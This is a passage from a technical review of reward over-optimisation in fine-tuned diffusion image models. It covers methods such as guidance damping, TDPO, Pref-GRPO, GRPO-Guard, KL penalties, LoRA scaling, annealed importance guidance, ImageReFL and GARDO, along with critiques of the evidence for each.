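| One sample | $\sqrt{\pi u}\,e^{-u}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{u})$ | $e^{-2u}$ | 1.28 and 0.018 |

Here $\mathrm{erfi}(z)$ is $\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{y^2}dy$. Once $u$ passes about 0.85, the one-sample mean overshoots the target, which the exact mean never does.

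Suppose, for illustration, that the base model's saturation averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the reward is highest at 0.50. With $u=2$, exact guidance gives an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.022. One-sample guidance gives an average of 0.528 and a standard deviation of 0.007, so its images are saturated beyond the point where the reward is highest, and nearly all to the same degree. Their average reward is slightly higher than under exact guidance because they vary so little. Exact guidance could reach the same average reward with a slightly larger $\lambda$, at a KL divergence of 1.7 from the base model, compared with 4.8 for the one-sample method. Since the reward function and the average reward are the same in both cases, the extra divergence comes from the algorithm alone.

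Drawing more samples helps very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the results of the $k$-sample and one-sample methods grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$. By that bound, doubling the improvement available from 8 samples could take 4,096. They propose instead to weaken the push while the outcome is still uncertain:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,v_t}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v\,(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2 v}$$

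The variance $v_t$ measures how much the finished picture can still vary at time $t$. It falls from $v$ at the start to 0 at the end, so with $u=2$ the push starts at a fifth of its full strength. For a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, this damping restores the exact result without extra computation. Reducing the constant $\lambda$ instead does not restore the exact result. If $\lambda$ is reduced until the one-sample method gives the right variance, 0.2, the mean still moves 97% of the way to the target instead of 80%.

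One-sample guidance can also optimise too little. Suppose the base model makes two separate kinds of picture equally often, and the reward penalises one kind by a constant amount. The reward's gradient is then zero within each kind, so guidance leaves the split at 50:50, however strong the penalty. Generating $n$ pictures and keeping the one with the highest reward gives the unpenalised kind with probability $1-2^{-n}$, which is about 94% for four pictures.

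#### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then applied damping to the flow-matching model FLUX.1-dev. To guess the finished picture at each step they used a diamond map, a network that jumps from a noisy picture to one it might become. They tried three rewards:

- The blueness reward subtracts the average red and green values from the average blue value. Plain guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into flat blue with no artist or candles, and washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With damping, the pictures were still very blue, but the artist stayed in warm candlelight and the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue.
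- The brightness reward is the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the average outside it. Plain guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle. With damping the welder stayed, and the reward was still high.
- The last reward was ImageReward. For a prompt about an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, plain guidance left out the brush, and damping brought it back. In another test the prompt asked for a dull, desaturated market, while the reward model scored the picture against a request for a vibrant one. Plain guidance brightened the lamps and left the rest washed out, whereas damping improved colour across the scene.

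The market test shows that hacking a preference model doesn't always produce too much colour. But these results are sample pictures, and damping weakens the push at nearly every step, so some of the improvement could come from weaker guidance. The formula also needs the variance $v$, which has no single value for real images, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to adjust. They leave the extension to reinforcement learning as an open problem, and their proof does not cover methods that change the model's weights.

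### Scoring only the finished picture

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early account for reward tuning, attributes the problem to two biases. The first comes from treating generation as a long chain of steps but scoring only the final image, which they call a mismatch with the inductive bias of diffusion models, the structure built into how these models work. The second is primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning to overfit its earliest experience.

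Their method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), gives every step a reward of its own. A small network, the critic, looks at the noisy picture $x_t$ and predicts the final score. The step's reward is the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

$$\mathcal{T}(x_t, c) = R(x_0, c) - \mathcal{R}_\phi(x_t, c)$$

TDPO also updates the model separately for each denoising step, so it makes 100 updates in each round of training, compared with 2 in the original DDPO.

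Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal reward, which few others did. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for aesthetic score with TDPO, DDPO and AlignProp, and picked models whose pictures scored within 0.1 of 7. Pictures from DDPO and AlignProp had similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while TDPO's were more varied and closer to their prompts. They also plotted a second reward model's score against the training reward, and the second score held up better under TDPO than under the other two methods. Sample pictures from one random seed are weak evidence, and the second reward model shares many of the first one's blind spots, but the comparison is well designed.

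In another experiment, running DDPO with 100 updates per round instead of 2 raised the reward faster and made over-optimisation worse. Both runs used the same reward function, so the result supports the view that training settings affect over-optimisation, even if the two biases are not the explanation.

The inductive-bias argument doesn't yet explain why noisier credit for the denoising steps should lead to worse pictures at the same score. A policy gradient computed from a single final score still points, on average, towards higher expected reward. Giving every step equal credit makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change the objective.

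Zhang and colleagues looked for primacy bias by sorting the critic's units into active ones and dormant ones, which hardly respond to any input. Earlier work in reinforcement learning had found that resetting dormant units restores a network's ability to learn. Here, resetting them made over-optimisation worse, while resetting the active units reduced it. The researchers concluded that dormant units restrain over-optimisation and that the primacy bias is in the active ones. DDPO and GRPO also over-optimise, but they have no critic, so primacy bias in the critic can't be the cause there.

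#### Credit for each step since 2025

Later work has kept TDPO's idea of scoring individual steps. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes hacking to applying the same reward at every denoising step. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards for exploration at intermediate steps and shows sample pictures in which hacking is milder. Liu, He and Li's survey of GRPO describes several ways to divide credit among the steps. For example, DenseGRPO scores the predicted clean picture before and after each step and uses the difference as that step's reward. TempFlow-GRPO splits a partly denoised picture into several continuations and compares their final scores.

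Most of these methods aim to speed up learning, which does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. DenseGRPO raised PickScore to 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO, but PickScore is a proxy that over-optimisation can inflate. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that TempFlow-GRPO's step weighting sped up training but also made quality decline much earlier.

### Dividing by a small spread

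GRPO divides each picture's score by the spread of scores in its group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, argue that this makes trivial differences look important, an effect they call illusory advantage. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give a clear example with CLIP scores for two groups of four pictures:

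| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |
| Narrow gaps | 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |

The gaps in the upper row are ten times as wide, but both groups change the model's weights equally strongly. Sun and colleagues also prove that the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true advantage, because it gives extra emphasis to cases where the scores barely differ.

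Score normalisation could explain why tuning doesn't slow down by itself. As training goes on, the pictures for a prompt become more alike and their scores move closer together. This would shrink the updates, but normalisation rescales the scores so that a difference of a thousandth of a point late in training counts as much as a difference of a tenth did at the start.

But this explanation also depends on a fault in the reward. If the tiny differences in reward were pure noise, they would favour a different kind of picture each time and mostly cancel out. They push the model steadily in one direction only if they are systematic, for example if the reward model gives slightly higher scores to more vivid pictures. Normalisation then amplifies that bias. Wang, Li and colleagues similarly note that shrinking or clipping the advantages can soften the updates but cannot remove the pull towards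 unreliable gains.

#### Comparing pictures in pairs

Pref-GRPO, the method of Wang, Li and colleagues, replaces scores with win rates. A reward model compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}\big(x^i \text{ beats } x^j\big)$$

The Pref-GRPO paper tuned FLUX.1-dev with this method and compared it with Flow-GRPO trained on ordinary scores. On the paper's own benchmark of how well images follow prompts, the base model scored 61.3, Flow-GRPO with the UnifiedReward model 63.6 and Pref-GRPO 69.5. Pref-GRPO also did best on four automatic scores of image quality.

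This doesn't show that normalisation was the problem, because the pairwise judge is also a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think. Nor do win rates remove the amplification. If the judge ranks eight pictures consistently, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1, whether the pictures are nearly identical or very different, so the best picture always has an advantage of 1.53 after normalisation. The gain may therefore come mostly from a judge that is better at choosing between similar pictures. Running the same method with win rates taken from the ordinary UnifiedReward scores would help separate the two explanations.

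#### Keeping the size of the gap

Sun and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their method stops dividing by each group's spread and uses

$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the picture's score minus the group's average. With a positive $\gamma$, large gaps count more than in proportion to their size and small gaps count less. To keep the updates stable, the method then divides by the spread across a whole batch of prompts.

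Sun and colleagues compared their method with DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO, using the same rewards and training settings. On FLUX.1-dev their method scored 0.67 on GenEval, against 0.54 for DanceGRPO. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. An oversaturated picture can still pass every GenEval check, but their pictures also had less of the exaggerated contrast that DanceGRPO often produced. The runs did not end at equal reward, but the new method raised both of the scores tracked in training faster than DanceGRPO did, so the lower contrast was not simply a result of slower progress.

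### A clipping rule that works on one side

To limit each update, GRPO divides the probability of each denoising step under the new model by its probability under the old one. If an image has a positive advantage, a step stops counting towards the objective once this ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, the step stops counting once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. The rule is the same for language models and image models.

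Wang, Liang and colleagues found that in flow-matching models the rule hardly ever restrains positive updates. Each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian, which gives the ratio the form

$$\log \text{ratio} = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the centres of the old and new Gaussians, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is the random noise of the draw. The last term averages zero and the one before it is always negative, so the logarithm is negative on average. Wang, Liang and colleagues conclude that ratios rarely reach the upper limit. However, the average of an exact probability ratio is always 1, so the formula alone does not settle how often that happens. Their counts, in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, are more convincing. They report that no ratio in Flow-GRPO exceeded the upper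 limit at any step, while many fell below the lower limit at the last step. The limits therefore restrict training when the model learns to avoid a bad picture, but not when it learns to copy a high-scoring one.

The size of the updates also varies across steps, by a factor of about 20 in Flow-GRPO. GRPO-Guard, the method of Wang, Liang and colleagues, removes the negative term, rescales the rest so that the same limits suit every step, and evens out the updates so that their size varies by a factor of only about 2.5. When they added these changes one at a time on a task that rewards correctly written text, removing the negative term alone greatly reduced the loss of quality.

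Without the repair, the writing in pictures from the text task took up more and more space until little else remained. Even the earliest denoising steps produced only the main subjects in a plain layout, and the last steps left noise and artefacts. DanceGRPO's pictures had horizontal and vertical stripes.

### Sharp rewards and reward gradients

A small change to a picture can abruptly change a reward model's score. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people barely notice but a classifier gives a different answer. If the score rises steeply in a direction unrelated to quality, an algorithm that follows the reward's gradient will push pictures in that direction.

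They measure sharpness as the largest drop in reward within a small distance $\rho$ of a picture, which they estimate with one step against the gradient:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which they used in training. These correlations are suggestive, but many quantities drift during training, and any two that drift steadily in opposite directions will be negatively correlated.

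One method optimises the lowest reward score among slight variations of each picture instead of the picture's own score, and does the same for small changes to the diffusion model's weights. It needs no change to the reward model, and has been added to four methods that backpropagate the reward, including ReFL and AlignProp. On one set of prompts, adding it to ReFL raised the training score from 34.95 to 35.81, PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13 and ImageReward from 0.79 to 0.90.

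AlignProp gained far more, from 24.93 to 32.02 on the training score. But the ordinary AlignProp run had barely improved on the base model's 23.57, so much of that gain may reflect a weak starting point. The training reward rose along with the other scores in every case, so none of these comparisons was made at a fixed reward. Kim and Sim acknowledge in the conclusion to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* that their evidence relies mainly on proxy rewards and a limited human study, which had 17 annotators.

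Sharpness is a property of the reward model, so this account overlaps with the faulty-reward view. It also gives a reason why some algorithms should exploit the fault more easily than others.

#### Do methods that use reward gradients hack more?

Many researchers blame the optimisation algorithm. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes backpropagating the reward as more efficient than policy gradients but more prone to over-optimisation. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that ReFL quickly raised the ImageReward score while the images filled with excessive detail and high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues also considered policy gradients less susceptible to over-optimisation, though these methods need many more samples.

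Backpropagation methods could plausibly over-optimise more than policy-gradient methods, because the reward's gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score, including changes that nobody would think to make. Policy-gradient methods use only the scores of images the model has generated, so they find an exploit only if some sample already contains a trace of it. Many backpropagation methods also train only the late denoising steps, which leaves colour and texture as the main ways to raise the score. That might steer these methods towards oversaturation in particular, but researchers don't appear to have tested this separately.

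However, speed confounds most of the evidence. DRaFT raises its reward far faster than DDPO, so after the same amount of training it will have optimised the reward much further. Methods without reward gradients also over-optimise. Black and colleagues' turtles, Flow-GRPO's near-identical faces and DanceGRPO's stripes all came from algorithms that use only the reward's value.

The closest thing to a controlled test is a DNA experiment by Uehara and colleagues, which compared a penalised policy gradient with their own penalised method, which backpropagates the reward. Both reached the same learned reward, but backpropagation had the higher true reward. This counts against a simple rule that backpropagating the reward causes hacking, although DNA sequences are very different from photographs and both methods had a penalty. The hypothesis is more likely to hold for unpenalised training against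 a sharp reward model.

### Comparisons at equal reward

Wang, Liang and colleagues provide the largest set of equal-reward comparisons. They trained each model for the same number of steps with and without GRPO-Guard, and the final training scores were almost identical. Without GRPO-Guard, they used Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev. They measured quality by averaging HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each scaled so that the base model scored 1.

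| Model and training reward | Training score: ordinary | Training score: GRPO-Guard | Quality: ordinary | Quality: GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, written text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, written text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

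GRPO-Guard has the better quality score in every row, so the algorithms still differ in quality at equal reward. The size of the gap varies a lot. GRPO-Guard avoided all of the quality loss on FLUX.1-dev, but only about a third of it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GenEval. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures from the GenEval and text tasks also clearly preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality.

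The learning rate remains a confound, because GRPO-Guard used a third of Flow-GRPO's rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two thirds of DanceGRPO's on FLUX.1-dev. Wang, Liang and colleagues chose the lower rates because their method changes the size of the updates, but lower rates could themselves reduce the damage, as the DDPO runs with different update frequencies suggest. Such an effect would still support the view that optimisation matters, but not the specific explanation about clipping.

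In the experiments on E-GRPO, two algorithms reached the same HPS score, but the match to the prompt fell more than three times as far with one as with the other.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm affects how much damage a given reward does, but they are much weaker evidence about colour, because none of them includes a measure of saturation. A drift towards vivid colour could even raise the quality score in the table, since a third of that score comes from HPSv2, the reward that gave Wang, Li and colleagues oversaturated pictures when they trained on it.

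Wang, Li and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence about the direction of the drift. They tuned FLUX.1-dev with the same algorithm, Flow-GRPO, on two different rewards. Training on HPSv2 made the pictures oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Since only the reward differed, it must have determined which way the colours shifted. Wang, Liang and colleagues likewise say that GRPO-Guard cannot fully remove hacking that comes from the reward model itself.

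## Methods that hold the model near its starting point

Better rewards and algorithms reduce the damage from reward tuning, but none tested so far removes it. Developers can also limit the damage by keeping the tuned model close to the base model, whose pictures may be dull but are rarely grotesque. The tuned model then cannot score as high on the reward, and its colours stay close to the base model's, which are not always natural.

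### The KL penalty in a diffusion model

Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence between the finished pictures of a fine-tuned diffusion model and those of the original. The same picture can arise from countless sequences of noisy pictures, and its probability is the sum over all of them. The probability of a single sequence is easy to compute, so researchers instead penalise the divergence between the two models' distributions over sequences.

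With a sampler that adds noise, each step has the form

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) + d_t z$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and the sampler fixes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $d_t$ in advance. Suppose the tuned model and the base model take this step from the same noisy picture. The term $a_t x_t$ is the same for both, so the centres of their Gaussians differ by $b_t(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{base}})$. Dividing the squared distance by twice the variance gives the divergence of the step:

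$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{b_t^2}{2d_t^2}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

The probability of a whole sequence is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum and the divergences of the steps add up. Both models start from the same pure noise, which contributes nothing. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{sequences}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{finished pictures})$$

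where the average runs over sequences from the tuned model. The inequality holds because the finished picture is only the end of the sequence, and ignoring the rest can hide differences between the models but cannot create them.

Jena and colleagues used a simpler version, with one weight $\lambda$ for every step:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c) - \lambda\sum_t \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

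At each step the developer runs both networks on the same noisy picture and subtracts the squared difference between their noise predictions.

The bound can be loose because two models can reach the same pictures by different routes. The penalty then lowers the achievable reward for a difference that no viewer could notice. Passaro and colleagues make a similar point about flow-matching models, where the usual penalty compares predicted velocities and so constrains the route instead of the pictures. With a deterministic sampler, $d_t$ is zero and the ratio $b_t^2/2d_t^2$ is undefined. The plain sum is then just a convenient measure of how much the network's predictions have changed.

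Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, combine the penalty with a value network, which predicts the final reward from a noisy picture. They backpropagate this prediction at every denoising step, so the method also works for rewards with no usable derivative, such as file size. To prevent collapse, they subtract

$$\eta\,\big\|x_{t-1} - x^{\text{base}}_{t-1}\big\|^2$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the tuned model's next picture and $x^{\text{base}}_{t-1}$ is one that the base model draws from the same $x_t$. They prove that the gradient of this squared distance is $2d_t^2$ times the gradient of the KL divergence. A single $\eta$ for all steps is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with weight $2\eta d_t^2$, which is heaviest where the sampler adds the most noise. In the usual schedules that is early in generation, when the layout forms.

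The penalty in VARD also helps keep the reward signal accurate, because the value network first learns from the base model's noisy images and its predictions are most reliable near them. Dai and colleagues keep updating the network during tuning so that its predictions stay accurate as the model changes.

The reward that these methods give up is easiest to see when researchers know the true data distribution and can measure the distance from it. In *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024), unpenalised DDPO reached the highest average reward, but its samples lay far from the data. DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, and the study's own method both gave up some reward and stayed close to the data. The base model in this comparison already matched the data closely.

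### Choosing the penalty weight

Developers have to choose $\lambda$ before training, and each value needs its own run. In 2024 Jena and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), using DRaFT with PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. Each run took 4 hours on 8 H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Testing every value on both models with both rewards takes 32 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours.

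SDXL's pictures looked best at a weight of about 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at weights that suited SDXL, and its pictures looked best at 0.1. Since 0.1 was the lowest weight tested, the best value for that model may be lower. A developer therefore cannot safely copy a weight from one model to another, even when the two share the same basic architecture, as these do.

In theory, a heavier penalty keeps the model closer to its base, so the breakdown was probably a failure of training. A large weight also multiplies the gradient, which can make the updates unstable. Jena and colleagues passed gradients through only the last denoising step, for both the reward and the penalty. All steps share the same weights, so the earlier steps changed too, but the penalty did not correct them directly. These runs may therefore understate what a penalty on every step can do.

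### Scaling down the weight change

Many tuning methods leave the base model's weights alone and train a small set of add-on weights called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This makes restraint possible after training. Clark and colleagues multiplied the add-on by a factor $\alpha'$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha'\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $\alpha'=0$ this is the base model, and at $\alpha'=1$ it is the fully tuned one. One training run gives the whole range.

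Jena and colleagues show that LoRA scaling resembles a penalty on the weights. Suppose tuning has reached a minimum $\theta^* = \theta_{\text{base}} + \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ of the loss, which here is minus the reward. Near the minimum the loss is approximately $(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. Now add a penalty $\alpha(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})^\top H(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})$ for leaving the base weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

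$$H(\theta-\theta^*) + \alpha H(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

so $\alpha' = 1/(1+\alpha)$. Keeping 80% of the weight change is equivalent to a penalty with $\alpha=0.25$.

The proof assumes that training ended at a minimum and that the loss keeps its simple shape all the way back to the base model. An over-optimising model is often still gaining reward when training stops, so neither assumption is reliable. The scaling works without the proof and requires no extra computation during training or generation.

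Jena and colleagues found that LoRA scaling did well on FID, measured against the base model's pictures, but worse on recall, especially for SDXL. Recall is the share of the base model's range of pictures that the tuned model still covers. LoRA scaling tended to balance reward and variety better than the KL penalty for models tuned on PickScore, and the reverse tended to be true for models tuned on HPSv2.

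### The base model early, the tuned model late

A KL penalty and LoRA scaling both act on the whole denoising process. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because the early steps settle most of the variety, so the restraint should be strong early and weak late. Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), samples from a blend of the two models:

$$p_{\text{AIG}}(x_t) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_t)^{\gamma(t)}\;p_\theta(x_t)^{1-\gamma(t)}$$

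The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of generation. A diffusion network's noise prediction is, up to a known factor, the gradient of the log probability of the noisy picture. Taking the logarithm turns the powers into multipliers, so the sampler only has to average two predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_\theta$$

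AIG needs no retraining, and a user can try different schedules for $\gamma$. But the sampler has to run both networks at every step where $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Jena and colleagues measured reward against variety for many settings of each method. AIG gave the best trade-off, though by a smaller margin for models tuned on HPSv2. The researchers also ran a user study in which 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. They chose 40 complex prompts by hand and generated 50 pictures per prompt from each model. Participants saw nine random pictures from AIG beside nine from ordinary DRaFT, and could prefer either set or call them equal. AIG won clearly on variety and quality, and did about as well as DRaFT on following the prompt. These preferences held for both image models and both rewards, and giving every participant equal weight changed the results little.

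The study is good evidence that AIG repairs some of the damage done by unrestrained tuning. It compared AIG with nothing else, so it does not show that people would prefer AIG to a well-chosen KL penalty or to LoRA scaling.

The evidence on colour is less favourable. Spectral distance, one of the measures of variety, compares the spread of two sets of pictures in a network's feature space and deliberately ignores any shift between them. It would therefore miss a change that moved every picture's features by the same amount towards vivid colour. Jena and colleagues also found that tuned models drew cartoon-like pictures even for photo prompts. On these prompts, AIG's pictures matched the prompt slightly less well than those made with LoRA scaling, which they attribute to AIG keeping more of the tuned model's style. This makes sense, because AIG uses the tuned model for the late steps.

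AIG also assumes that every kind of picture the base model makes has a high-reward version close to it. Jena and colleagues think this is usually true of style but often false for counts and positions. If the base model draws three dogs when the prompt asks for four, changing the late steps will not add the fourth.

### Tuning the late steps on real images

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradual blend with a switch, called combined generation, in which the base model handles the first steps and the reward-tuned model handles the rest. This works with any tuned model, but one tuned with ordinary ReFL needed at least half of the steps to produce attractive pictures, and with that many steps it determined much of the layout. Sorokin and colleagues think this happens because ReFL generates its training pictures with the tuned model from the first step, so the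 model can start optimising for reward early.

The second method, also called ImageReFL, trains the model to make large changes late in denoising. It adds noise to a real photograph from the COCO dataset up to an intermediate step, lets the model denoise it, and backpropagates the reward of the result. To keep training stable, it also uses the ordinary diffusion loss on the real photograph and an ordinary ReFL update at every fourth training step. The tuned model then needs to run for only the last 10 of 40 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 with SDXL.

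The table shows results from tuning on HPSv2.1. FID is the distance from 10,000 COCO photographs, and variety is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, measured in the features of the vision network DINO.

| Image model | Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 48.4 | 0.172 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 42.5 | 0.231 |
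| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL, combined generation | 36.83 | 22.00 | 39.8 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 39.9 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 45.3 | 0.153 |
| SDXL | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 42.2 | 0.233 |
| SDXL | ReFL, combined generation | 37.02 | 23.25 | 29.0 | 0.232 |
| SDXL | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 31.7 | 0.212 |

On SDXL, ImageReFL lowered the training reward by 2.3 points but raised PickScore, which was not used in this training, and reduced FID by almost a third. Most of the gain in fidelity probably comes from leaving the early steps to the base model rather than from training on real photographs, since combined generation with an ordinary ReFL model had a slightly better FID. Classifier-free guidance may also contribute, because the base model's steps used it and the tuned model's steps did not.

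In a study with 20 people and 4,800 votes, participants found ImageReFL's images more varied than ReFL's in 69% to 77% of comparisons. They also found its images more attractive in about 70% of comparisons for three of the four combinations of image model and reward, but in only 46% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on HPSv2.1. The method needs two sets of weights during generation, and Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward model can still introduce artefacts.

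### Penalising only doubtful pictures

He and colleagues built GARDO on their view that only pictures with misleading scores need a penalty. For each picture the method computes the share $w$ of the other pictures in the batch that the picture outscores, once with the training reward $r$ and once with each of two cheap auxiliary models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. The doubt about a picture is the gap between the results:

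$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

A picture that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary models has a doubt score of 0.70. GARDO initially penalises the 10% of pictures with the highest doubt scores, and it adjusts this share during training.

GARDO also replaces its reference model with a copy of the current tuned model once the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after at most 100 updates. To give more weight to pictures that are both good and unusual, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in its group.

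He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with two algorithms, GRPO and DiffusionNFT. The table includes PickScore and HPSv3 because neither was used in training. GARDO's tables also count ImageReward and the aesthetic score as "unseen", but the method uses them to help decide which pictures to penalise.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
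| Base model | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GRPO, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
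| DiffusionNFT, GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after 400 steps, compared with 0.72 for the plain KL penalty, and it also scored higher on the unseen metrics. With GRPO, GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval, but the plain penalty gave higher scores on both unseen metrics, and GARDO's HPSv3 score ended below the base model's. Every DiffusionNFT run, including the one with GARDO, lost at least a third of the base model's variety.

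The plain penalty also makes it harder for a model to learn things the base model cannot do. He et al. trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested on prompts asking for ten. The base model got these right only 1% of the time. The tuned model got them right 28% of the time with no penalty, but 9% with a penalty weight of 0.04. GARDO reached 38%.

GARDO measures doubt by how much reward models disagree, so it does not detect a bias they share. If the training reward and both auxiliary models favour a vivid picture, GARDO will probably not penalise it. HPSv3 is not a good check for this bias, because Fang and colleagues found that it favours unnaturally vivid versions of photographs.

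The other weakness is that the reference moves. Resets add up like Fan and colleagues' repeated rounds of training, so if each round reached its penalised optimum, $N$ rounds would be equivalent to a penalty $N$ times weaker. In the earlier saturation example, a weight of 0.10 moves the average from 0.40 to 0.425, but ten rounds would take it to 0.65. GARDO's rounds are short and it penalises few pictures, so these numbers show only the direction of drift. The updated penalty limits how fast the model moves but not how far. On a task that rewards correctly written text, GARDO's HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400. The drop is small and comes from a single comparison, but it is consistent with slow drift.

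### Real data in place of the base model

A more basic objection to the KL penalty is that it compares the two networks on noisy images that the tuned model produced. As tuning continues, these may be images of a kind that was rare in the base model's training data, where its predictions are a poor guide. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, consider this the main cause of reward hacking in diffusion models.

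The evidence comes from Cosmos2.5, an NVIDIA video generator tuned with Flow-GRPO and a heavy penalty weight of 0.1. The KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures later appeared in the videos, so a steady KL divergence does not guarantee steady quality. The experiment does not prove that the base model's bad predictions were to blame, because a faulty reward could also degrade the videos while the KL divergence stays constant.

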